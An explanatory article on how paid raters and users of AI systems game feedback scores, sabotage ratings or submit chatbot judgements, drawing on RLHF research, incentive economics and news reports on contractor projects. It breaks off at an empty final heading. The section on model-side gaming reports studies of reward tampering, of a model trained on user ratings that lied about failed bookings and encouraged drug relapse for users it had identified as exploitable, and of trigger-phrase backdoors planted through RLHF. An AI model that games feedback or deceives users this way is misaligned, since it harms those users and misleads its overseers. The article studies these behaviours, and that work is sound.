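# How people who give feedback to AI systems game their scores or teach the system their own habits

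## What does it mean for a person giving feedback to game a score?

Many AI systems learn partly from feedback given by the people who use or test them, known as feedback providers. This feedback includes ratings, comparisons between answers and written corrections, along with traces of ordinary behaviour such as clicks, edits and accepted suggestions. Companies use it to train their systems to do more of what providers approve of. Some providers are paid, and their employers judge their work by its speed, by how often they agree with colleagues, or by the share of their contributions that pass review. Provider gaming means raising such a score in ways that do not make the feedback more useful for training, and may make it less useful.

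Gaming a score is a kind of specification gaming, which DeepMind, the AI company, defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its human example is a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets better marks without learning the material. Copying homework mostly harms the student, but a gamed rating becomes training data and harms the people who later use the system.

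### How a system learns from ratings

The standard way to train a language model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still describes it as the dominant method. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps.

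Developers first collect people's judgements. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and a person marks which of two is better or ranks a longer list. If several people judge the same answers, the developers must also decide how to combine their judgements, for instance by majority vote.

Next, the developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a number. They adjust it until its numbers match the human choices as closely as possible. The usual measure of misfit for pairwise comparisons is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where A is the answer the person preferred, B is the other answer, r is the reward model's number, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The misfit is small when A scores well above B and large when B scores well above A.

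Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. No person reads the answers at this stage, so whatever the reward model learned from the raters, good or bad, shapes the training. Direct Preference Optimization, a newer method related to RLHF, trains directly on the raters' comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still depends on the same human judgements.

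Casper and colleagues write the collection step as y = f(H, x, ε). The feedback y on an example x depends on the human H, whose wishes are assumed to match some reward function, and on random noise ε. The formula has no term for what H gains by giving one answer over another. This omission matters because shortcuts that many raters share do not average out over many comparisons, as random noise tends to, so the reward model learns them as if they were the raters' opinions. Casper and colleagues concede that the framework departs from reality in several ways, and on this point they note that evaluators are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to take shortcuts.

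### The provider's score and usefulness

A provider's score is the measure that decides their pay, rank or continued employment. Usefulness is how much a piece of feedback improves the system at its intended task. An employer wants useful feedback but observes the score, and a provider who games the score exploits the difference between the two.

Suppose a rater earns 50 cents per comparison and is comparing two answers to a medical question that disagree about one claim. The rater can spend ten minutes looking the claim up, or one minute glancing at both answers and picking the one that sounds more confident. At that pace, a rater who looks things up finishes six comparisons an hour and earns $3, while one who glances finishes sixty and earns $30.

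The employer guards against careless work by mixing in golden questions, which are tasks with a known answer. But these need answers that nobody disputes, and a rater who only glances at such questions tends to get them right too. Suppose the careful rater passes 96 percent of them and the glancing rater 93 percent. To tell the two rates apart with conventional reliability (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), the employer would need about 900 golden questions per rater. If one comparison in twenty is a golden question, the careful rater reaches that number after 3,000 hours of work. Until then, any pass mark low enough for the careful rater to meet will usually let the glancing rater pass too.

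Suppose one comparison in three depends on a claim that needs looking up. On the rest, both raters choose correctly, so the fast rater supplies ten times as many good judgements per hour. Speed is not gaming in itself. But in an hour of glancing, the fast rater also judges twenty comparisons that needed a lookup, and decides all of them by tone. If the more confident answer is wrong half the time, ten of those judgements teach the reward model to prefer a false claim to a true one, and all twenty push it toward a confident manner. The rater earns ten times as much, but the feedback on questions that needed a human check is useless or harmful. Raising the pay per comparison would only strengthen the temptation to rush, a problem that economists studied in other kinds of work long before AI.

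The example assumes that everyone agrees on what a good judgement is. Coyne argues that designers of these systems often leave this unsettled, and distinguishes three roles that raters may play. They may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the wider population. Checking raters' answers against the designers' comes close to measuring usefulness when the raters' job is to extend the designers' views. But when raters speak for a population, their disagreements are part of what the designers need to know, and a score based on agreement penalises raters for revealing them, so it can fail to measure usefulness even if nobody games it.

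### Error, sabotage and misreporting

Bad feedback doesn't prove gaming, because good feedback is hard to give. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people evaluating machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A rater who tries to find the right answer and fails has made an honest error, even if the resulting judgement is identical to a gamed one. If the employer could check every judgement perfectly and based pay on the results, a rater who had been gaming would start looking things up, while one who had been honestly mistaken would carry on as before. Casper and colleagues list corner-cutting among the simple mistakes that come from limited time, attention or care. That grouping is understandable, since a tired rater on a quota may be doing some of each, but the remedies differ. Training and clearer instructions help with error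 but do little for a rater who already knows how to do the job and loses money by doing it.

Even users with every reason to help often give poor feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, start from a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which just under 4 percent contained any feedback at all, much of it as terse as "wrong". They interviewed 16 people about what gets in the way and found four barriers:

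- Common ground: the chatbot drifts away from the goal, and the user gives up or starts a new conversation.
- Verifiability: checking an answer takes effort, so users under time pressure rely on a gut check.
- Communication: users can tell that something is off and cannot put it into words.
- Informativeness: users type too little for the system to work with, often simply repeating the request.

Several of the less experienced participants had not known that they could give feedback. In a second study, 20 people completed tasks with ordinary ChatGPT and with a version that had built-in aids for overcoming these barriers. They gave better feedback, and gave it more often, with the aids. The samples are small, and the interviews rely on people's own accounts of their habits, but none of these people was being scored. Some of the vague or hasty feedback that an employer finds among paid raters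 would therefore probably be there under any pay scheme.

A saboteur wants the model to come out worse, or dangerous in some specific way, whereas a rater who games the score would be just as content if the model turned out well. Casper and colleagues describe how sabotage could work where raters hold open-ended conversations with a model. The saboteur uses a chosen trigger phrase and prefers the harmful answer whenever it appears, hoping that the finished model will misbehave whenever someone types the phrase. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether such attacks are feasible on RLHF, though a similar attack has worked with very few examples in instruction tuning, where a model learns from sample instructions and replies.

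A person can also misreport strategically, by stating preferences they do not hold in order to move the trained model toward an outcome they want. For example, a rater who finds a model slightly too lenient might mark every lenient answer as the worst possible, to shift the average further. The rater does this out of concern for how the model turns out, not for pay, and may sincerely believe that the result will be better for everyone.

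One person may do several of these things at once. For example, a saboteur who wants to remain a rater has to keep an acceptable score, and may game the checks to do so.

### When the model does the gaming

Much of the research concerns the reverse case, in which the AI system wins good ratings without serving the person who gives them. The vocabulary comes from work on artificial agents that maximise a reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) distinguish reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes its reward, from reward tampering, in which it modifies that process. In their running example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. If a programming mistake gives the agent reward for rocks, an agent that pushes rocks is gaming the reward. If the agent can change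 the reward for rocks by stepping onto a certain square, and does so to get reward for both rocks and diamonds, it is tampering.

Human feedback makes the line between gaming and tampering harder to draw, because the process that computes the reward now includes a person. Everitt and Hutter call it feedback tampering when an agent manipulates a user into giving feedback that raises the agent's reward without benefiting the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied behaviour that fits this description but called it feedback gaming. They think "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the person, such as a change in what the person wants, whereas their models exploited weaknesses in how users already gave feedback. They acknowledge that either term would be consistent with the mathematics.

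The experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to earn good ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it told users that failed bookings had gone through and encouraged people with a drug problem to give in, because those answers got better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise those users from notes about their character, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Other language models played the users, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from exploitable feedback, but not how often real people give such feedback. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit in one respect, because the model normally has no information about who will grade it and so can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

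Everitt and Hutter's distinction carries over to people. The glancing rater exploits a flaw in the pay rule and leaves the rule as it was. A rater who persuaded a supervisor to record failed checks as passed would be tampering with it. Provider gaming and gaming by the model can also feed each other. Once enough raters have let tone decide, a confident manner pays off with the reward model, and further training will find that out. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) 

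treats reward gaming as curable in principle by a better reward model, and leaves it open whether the cure works in practice. A better reward model needs better human judgements, and provider gaming cuts off the supply.

### Feedback that people do not set out to give

Everything so far concerns explicit feedback, a judgement that someone gives on purpose to help the system. Implicit feedback is a signal that the system infers from people's actions. According to *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton, 2018), people who give implicit feedback are working on their own task and may not know that a system is learning from them. One system in the review, ForceSPIRE, lets an analyst drag documents around a screen and infers from the movements how to arrange the rest. Its evaluators took it as a sign of success when users forgot that they were giving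 input to an algorithm.

An analyst who has forgotten the algorithm cannot be gaming a provider's score, because there is none to raise. The case still resembles provider gaming, because a signal again stands in for usefulness. A programmer may accept a suggested line of code because it is nearly right and quick to fix, and the system records approval. The signal reflects what people usually do, so a system that trains on it can pick up their habits along with their knowledge. Even so, implicit feedback is not necessarily worse than explicit feedback. Boukhelifa and colleagues report a comparison on a data-cleaning task in which implicit feedback led to fewer errors, although a clumsy interface for explicit feedback may explain part of the difference. If the programmer's employer began to rank staff by how many suggestions they accept, that number would become a provider's score, and staff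 could game it.

Some signals fall between the two kinds. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chatbots trained to attract "love" reactions from users. People click this reaction on purpose, but generally to close a conversation. The trained models asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said "bye!" more often, and the most heavily optimised one sometimes said it in every turn. Training had taught the models to try to end conversations because that was when users tended to react, even though no user had gamed the score.

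## Why can a stronger incentive make feedback less useful?

A bonus changes what people work on as well as how hard they work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the narrow skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, one teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

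### A bonus on a distorted score

In *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, Gibbons and Kaplan (2015) describe a simple model of the problem. They credit it to Feltham and Xie (1994) and place it in the spirit of Holmstrom and Milgrom's article and of Baker (1992). A worker earns w = s + bp, where s is a base wage, b is the bonus rate and p is the worker's score. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several activities, and a lists those efforts. The list g gives the amount that a unit of each activity adds to the score, and the list f gives the amount it adds to what the employer wants, which for a rater is usefulness (measured here in money). The score is then p = g·a and the usefulness is y = f·a, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

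Assume that effort on two activities costs the worker ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the last. The worker keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when aᵢ = bgᵢ for each activity i. The worker therefore chooses a = bg, which does not depend on f, and the employer gets usefulness of b(f·g).

Suppose a rater can judge carefully or take a shortcut. Careful judgement is useful (f = 1) but barely raises the score (g = 0.2). The shortcut is harmful (f = −0.5) but raises the score much more (g = 1). At a bonus rate of 1, the rater puts in 0.2 units of careful judgement and 1 unit of shortcuts. Usefulness is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the employer pays a bonus of 1.04 for feedback that makes the model worse. Doubling the bonus rate doubles both efforts, so usefulness falls to −0.6. The bonus payment quadruples because the rater earns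 twice as much per point on twice as many points.

If the shortcut is merely useless (f = 0), usefulness is 0.2b, which is positive at any positive bonus rate, but the gaming can still waste a lot of money. At a bonus rate of 1, the rater's effort costs 0.52 and produces usefulness of only 0.2, and total pay has to cover that effort or the rater will leave. Gibbons and Kaplan give the best rate as b* = (‖f‖/‖g‖) cos θ, where ‖f‖ and ‖g‖ are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. For the useless shortcut, the best rate is about 0.19. For the harmful one, the angle is about 105 degrees and the formula gives −0.29. A negative rate would fine raters for scoring well, and the formula gives one only because it allows a negative amount of shortcuts, which no real rater can supply. The employer therefore does best to ignore this score and pay a flat wage.

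*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. The angle measures distortion. Risk comes from random variation in the score, which makes pay unpredictable. When effort on one activity doesn't change how hard the others are, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model puts the best bonus rate for an activity at B/(1 + rcσ²), where B is the value of an extra unit of effort, r is the worker's aversion to risk, c is how quickly effort gets harder, and σ² is the variance of the noise. With B = 1, c = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 0.5, the best rate is half what it would be without noise. Noise alone can shrink a worthwhile bonus but cannot make it harmful. An employer can also reduce noise by checking more of each rater's work, but more checks of the same kind don't reduce distortion if a rater who takes shortcuts passes them too.

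### When activities compete for time

In the example so far, a higher bonus makes the rater do more careful work, 0.2 units at a rate of 1 and 0.4 at a rate of 2. All the harm comes from the shortcuts added on top. But a rater's time is limited, so skimming leaves less of it for looking things up. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore let the cost of effort depend only on the total across all activities. They also assume that people like working up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still puts in some effort and is willing to divide it as the employer asks.

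Suppose a rater on flat pay puts in one unit of careful effort, producing feedback with a usefulness of 1. The employer then introduces a tiny bonus, at a rate of 0.01. The rater now earns 0.01 for a unit of effort spent on shortcuts and 0.002 for a unit spent on care. Both are equally tiring, so the rater switches entirely to shortcuts, and usefulness drops to about −0.5. Even if the shortcuts were useless rather than harmful, usefulness would drop to zero, because the rater would no longer put any effort into care.

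Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this with the example of a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing if the contractor completely neglects the unmeasured part. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time, and any penalty for it leads them to put none there. Among contracts where pay varies linearly with the score, the best is therefore a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

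The sudden switch depends on a rater who has no preference between care and shortcuts except what the bonus supplies. Many people do have one. Suppose that the rater gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of careful work, and that each activity makes the other somewhat more tiring but does not fully replace it (an effort cost of ½a₁² + ½a₂² + ½a₁a₂). With f and g as before, and the harmful shortcut, the rater's best choices are:

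| Bonus rate | Careful judgement | Shortcuts | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.73 | −0.33 |

A small bonus helps here because shortcuts are not yet worth the trouble. Above a bonus rate of about 0.56, the rater starts taking shortcuts, and careful work declines as the rate rises further. For a rater who gets twice as much satisfaction from careful work, the threshold is about 1.11. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) reaches a related result about companies that pursue both profit and social impact, which is harder to measure. It may be best for such a company to appoint a manager who is biased towards impact, because the company can then reward profit strongly without distorting the manager's choices. By the same logic, an employer can pay a larger bonus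 to raters who care whether an answer is true before they start taking shortcuts.

### When flat pay is better

Flat pay works best when the score misses an important part of the job, that part competes for time with the rest, and workers would do some of it without a bonus. If a rater would do no work without a bonus, flat pay yields 0, which is still better than −0.3.

Employers can also improve the score. If careful judgement added 0.6 to it instead of 0.2, f·g in the example would rise from −0.3 to 0.1, and a small bonus would be worth paying. Another option is to divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, with stronger incentives for the first. For ratings, that could mean paying per comparison when the answer is easy to check and by the hour when it takes research,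 provided that someone can sort the questions in advance. Employers can also base a bonus on their own judgement of a worker's contribution. Gibbons and Kaplan note that no court could enforce such a promise, so it works only between parties who value their future dealings enough to keep it. That condition is hard to meet when a rater may work for a client for only one afternoon.

Much of the evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite concerns the contracts that firms choose. Anderson and Schmittlein found that, among makers of electronic components, the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm used its own sales staff instead of independent representatives. Strong incentives are still used in some settings. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants, which are otherwise very similar, typically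 get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to franchisees also owning the long-term value of the restaurant, which gives them a reason not to neglect it. Manufacturers that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely, which is consistent with the theory.

These patterns fit the theory, but firms may have other reasons for their choices. For example, home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, and Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that this may be because customers often change the design halfway through, which would void such a clause. Comparing contracts also doesn't measure how quality changes when an employer changes the same workers' pay, which is closer to what an employer of raters needs to know.

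### Gaming and improvement

Some people respond to a score by getting better at the job. *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early paper on how people adapt to automated decisions, describes gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" to gain an unintended advantage. Later researchers objected that much of this literature treated every adaptation as gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement, which raises both the score and the quality it is meant to measure, from gaming, which raises only the score. Under their formal test, a rule encourages gaming if average true quality stays the same or falls after people adapt.

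Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Rewarding contributions improves the applicants only if contributing makes people better programmers. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, the company gets more contributions but no extra skill. The applicants' past records may look the same in both cases. An employer of raters would have the same difficulty if, for example, careful raters tended to write longer explanations. Paying for length helps only if writing more makes a rater think harder.

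Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is as hard as working out cause and effect among the things being measured. They cite research from 2016 in which rewarding punctuality did not appear to improve productivity. But a score that measures only a symptom of quality can still encourage improvement if people find it easier to improve the quality than to fake the symptom.

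In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when an evaluator can make honest effort the best choice for someone with a fixed amount of effort to spend. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose a unit of effort adds 2 points to both the test and the homework if spent studying, 3 points to the test alone if spent cheating, and 3 points to the homework alone if spent copying. If only the test or only the homework counted, the student would cheat or copy. If each counts for half the grade, studying earns 2 points per unit of effort, while cheating or copying earns 1.5. But if studying added only 1 point to each, no weighting would make it the best choice.

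For the rater in the earlier example, careful judgement raises the only score a fifth as much as the shortcut does, so no reward based on that score alone can make care the better choice. Adding a second measure that the shortcut doesn't raise could help, but only if careful work raised that measure at least four-fifths as much as the best way of gaming it. Doubling the reward changes nothing in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, because total effort is fixed and only the relative weights matter. A bigger bonus does damage when it brings out extra effort, as in the first example, or displaces care that people would have taken anyway.

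Kleinberg and Raghavan do not consider it a robust solution for employers to keep the scoring rule secret, because people can infer the rule from the decisions it produces, and secrecy favours insiders. Still, people's knowledge will always be incomplete. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to people who do not fully understand the rule or what affects their score.

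### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the general problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". It also summarises a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways in which this happens. All four can affect an employer who selects or rewards raters by score:

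- Regressional: the score is only partly related to usefulness, so some of the top scorers are merely lucky.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones. Slightly faster raters may be more skilled, while the very fastest may not be reading.
- Causal: the score and usefulness share a cause, so raising one does not raise the other, as with longer explanations.
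- Adversarial: people deliberately exploit the score.

Selecting people by an imperfect score can still work well. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If the two are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for the goal and 0.5 for the discrepancy, the expected value of the goal among people who score above a very high threshold m is about two-thirds of m, so a higher threshold still selects better people. The outcome can reverse if extreme discrepancies are much more common than under a normal distribution, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from the discrepancy. In one example, where large discrepancies also tend to occur with low values of the goal, raising the threshold drives the goal towards its minimum.

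*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The useless and harmful shortcuts correspond loosely to these two cases. But Majka and El-Mhamdi note that their own analysis assumes no adversarial players, so it can describe an employer choosing among raters with fixed habits, but not raters who change their habits to be chosen.

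*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the adversarial form to AI, with the trained model as the adversary that manipulates its reward. In provider gaming, the adversary is the person whose judgements train the reward model. This form differs from the other three because raters react to whatever the employer does about the problem. If an employer notices that careful raters write long explanations and starts paying for length, careless raters have a reason to pad theirs. Length then stops being a good sign of care, even though it was one in the data that led the employer to pay for it.

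## How do people paid to rate AI answers raise their score without rating well?

Many thousands of people now rate AI answers for pay, most of them employed by outside firms rather than the AI companies that use their ratings. One such job is OpenAI's Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox described it in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), an article for the news site 404 Media based partly on leaked documents. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, contractors summarise what the user was trying to do in each conversation, critique several versions of the reply and rate them from one to seven. The aim is to make ChatGPT less flattering and more restrained. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that the contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts,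 and that the job reportedly pays over $50 an hour. One contractor called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves.

Other raters have to check more in less time. Thousands of people rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic, on subjects including medicine and astrophysics. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian article by Varsha Bansal in which one of these raters said she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each. Nieman Lab reported that Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, pays people by the hour to write test prompts and grade answers for accuracy and grammar.

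US platforms generally pay when a worker submits a task, while Chinese ones often pay only after someone checks that it meets a set standard, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. Some of Outlier's British job adverts warn that lower rates may apply to "project overtime phases", according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. On many projects, a second group of contractors reviews the first group's work, and raters whose work fails can lose their place.

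### Speed and volume

Time limits and pay per task tempt raters to glance at answers instead of checking them, as the fast rater described earlier did. At the extreme, a rater can submit arbitrary ratings.

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes a June 2025 report by the business magazine Inc., which drew on internal Scale AI documents and former workers. Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI, and was supposed to staff it with specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid because there were too few people to catch them. One former manager recalled that colleagues had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team, and said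 that nobody verified the degrees that clients asked for.

Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". If the safeguards worked, the spammers took Scale AI's money without affecting Google's models. Landymore wonders how much spam got through but doesn't know.

More recently, a contractor who has trained models for several AI companies told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that they either ignored the answers and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst. Choosing at random saves effort, so it fits the usual pattern of gaming. Picking the worst answer is sabotage, and it takes more work because the rater has to read the answers first. The contractor doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters, but said "it does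 feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. This is one anonymous person's description of their own conduct.

Careless work also turns up in small academic projects, where it can make cheap, unvetted labour expensive. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowd workers (people who do small tasks through an online marketplace) to judge whether "they" was singular or plural. They discarded the work of 23 because of inattention and poor quality. Since they still had to pay everyone, the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples and were more accurate than the crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English. Some of the 23 may have tried and failed, though, and judging pronouns is not the same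 as rating AI answers.

### Acceptance by a reviewer

Reviewers see a rating and the written reasons for it, but not how the rater reached them. The rater therefore only needs to submit ratings and reasons that look careful and follow the guidelines, which a chatbot can produce in seconds. In 2023, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed a Kenyan annotator who was having ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria instead of judging them himself. The annotator said that ChatGPT let him finish $10 tasks in minutes, and that he got high marks for quality.

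Some workers start using chatbots because they are afraid of failing review. In June 2026, Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that people who train AI models were secretly using chatbots to do the job, and that the practice seemed widespread. HuffPost Greece summarises his interviews with three workers, who appear under false names. "Carol" first used a chatbot to check her work for breaches of the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. Then she found it easier to run everything through one. She said she felt somewhat guilty about it.

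Another worker, "Bob", broke the rules by using AI for his tasks and was then promoted to a job catching others who did the same. He said management's attitude ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban. A reviewer who has used AI this way knows what to look for but may see little wrong with it. Reviewers on OpenAI projects are also contractors, and the rules forbid them to use AI in their reviews, presumably because they would be tempted to take the same shortcut.

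The person rating answers may not be the one who passed the entry checks. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in rater accounts, where people in low-wage countries pay for access to accounts that earn European or American rates. Someone using another person's account may still rate well, and one man who sold his own labour told the reporters that good work kept an account open. But a client who pays for a Spanish speaker from Spain, or for someone with a particular degree, cannot count on getting one. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain who did the work, Outlier did not answer directly. It said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

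### Apparent authenticity

Because chatbots can produce acceptable work so quickly, some employers now also check whether a person did it. Cox obtained internal documents on work for OpenAI, and according to one, a project can include more than ten thousand contractors. Cox also spoke to three contractors besides the one who picked bad answers. All three said reviewers may not use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One of the three called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". One contractor admitted to using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

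Mercor, the training company that hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. International Business Times notes that OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the article.

Reviewers can't directly see whether a person did the work, so they judge whether it looks human from its style and how quickly the contractor finished it. The rules for OpenAI's reviewers ban automated AI detectors as unreliable and advise reviewers to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". At Scale AI, by contrast, supervisors were told to use such a detector on the Google project. Both methods reward work that looks human, which a rater can produce without doing more of the thinking.

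It can also punish honest people, since a careful rater may write in a style that a reviewer associates with chatbots. OpenAI's reviewers must not tell contractors why they suspect them of using AI, so that cheats do not learn what to hide. This leaves someone who is falsely accused with nothing specific to answer. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found Scale AI files that listed some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned".

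### What is lost when a chatbot supplies the judgement

A chatbot's rating may not be worse than a hurried person's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 crowd workers label texts from earlier studies. Language models agreed with the human coders about as closely as those coders agreed with each other, on both easy and hard tasks. The crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did. If an employer only wants correct labels, a rater who secretly consults a chatbot may be supplying better ones.

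A developer pays raters for human judgement, since it can ask a chatbot for its opinion without hiring anyone. When a rater submits a chatbot's rating as their own, the developer cannot discount it or compare it with the human ratings, because nobody has marked it as a chatbot's.

When a rater asks a chatbot to judge replies, the most information is lost on questions about how people react. A chatbot can only predict whether people will find a reply flattering, for example. On a project like Lily, where raters are there to correct ChatGPT's habits, a rater who asks ChatGPT which reply is best also puts those habits into the data meant to correct them.

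Copying also removes the benefit of asking several people. Suppose five raters compare two answers, and each independently picks the better one 70 percent of the time. The majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If three of them instead copy the same verdict from a chatbot that is right 75 percent of the time, their three votes always decide the result, so the majority is right only 75 percent of the time. The group has become less accurate even though each of the three has become more accurate. The raters also agree with each other more often than before, which an employer could easily mistake for quality.

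Raters who only use a chatbot for suggestions lose some of their independence too. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw labels suggested by a language model and could accept or change them. These annotators accepted many of the suggestions, so their labels as a group moved towards the model's. They also felt more confident, although they worked no faster. Models tested against their labels scored much higher than they did against labels from people who had worked alone. The annotators had broken no rule, and the tasks were subjective, with answers on which people often reasonably differ. Carol's habit of checking her work with a chatbot could therefore have changed her answers, even though she thought of it as a precaution.

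### How common is it?

The best-known estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), who in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They used the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. There were only 44 workers, according to *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets*, so the estimate amounts to 15 to 20 people. Chatbots are also especially good at summarising, and Veselovsky and his colleagues say it is unclear whether the result applies to tasks they do less well. Picking the better of two answers takes one click, so a rater may gain less by asking a chatbot than someone who has to write a paragraph. But jobs like Project Lily also require written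 critiques.

Later evidence is less direct. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 said they had seen responses generated by language models. This doesn't measure how many workers used the models. The other 56 researchers may have designed their studies well, missed the problem or never looked for it. Only five of the 44 had used automated detectors, and nine had learned of the problem because workers told them. About 39 percent had rejected submissions, even though the signs researchers rely on are often subjective or impossible to verify.

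None of these figures covers people who rate AI answers for a living, and the news reports don't show how common the conduct is among them. One of Cox's sources said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", which is neither a count nor a rate. Even an exact number of dismissals would not show how many people used AI. If a project with ten thousand contractors dismissed a hundred of them for using it, the number who used it could be a hundred or several thousand, depending on how many the reviewers missed and how many they wrongly accused. Journalists also tend to hear from people with something to reveal. The reports do show that the conduct occurs on large commercial projects and that employers take it seriously enough to dismiss people.

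The reports also don't show that gamed ratings harmed any released model. Someone would have to know which ratings went into training and compare the model with one trained without them. Much of the coverage warns about a different harm, model collapse, in which models trained on machine-written text get steadily worse. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that this was a worst case and probably not happening in practice, since even 10 percent human data would prevent it. But a model could avoid collapse and still learn bad preferences from gamed ratings.

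### Is "gaming" a fair word?

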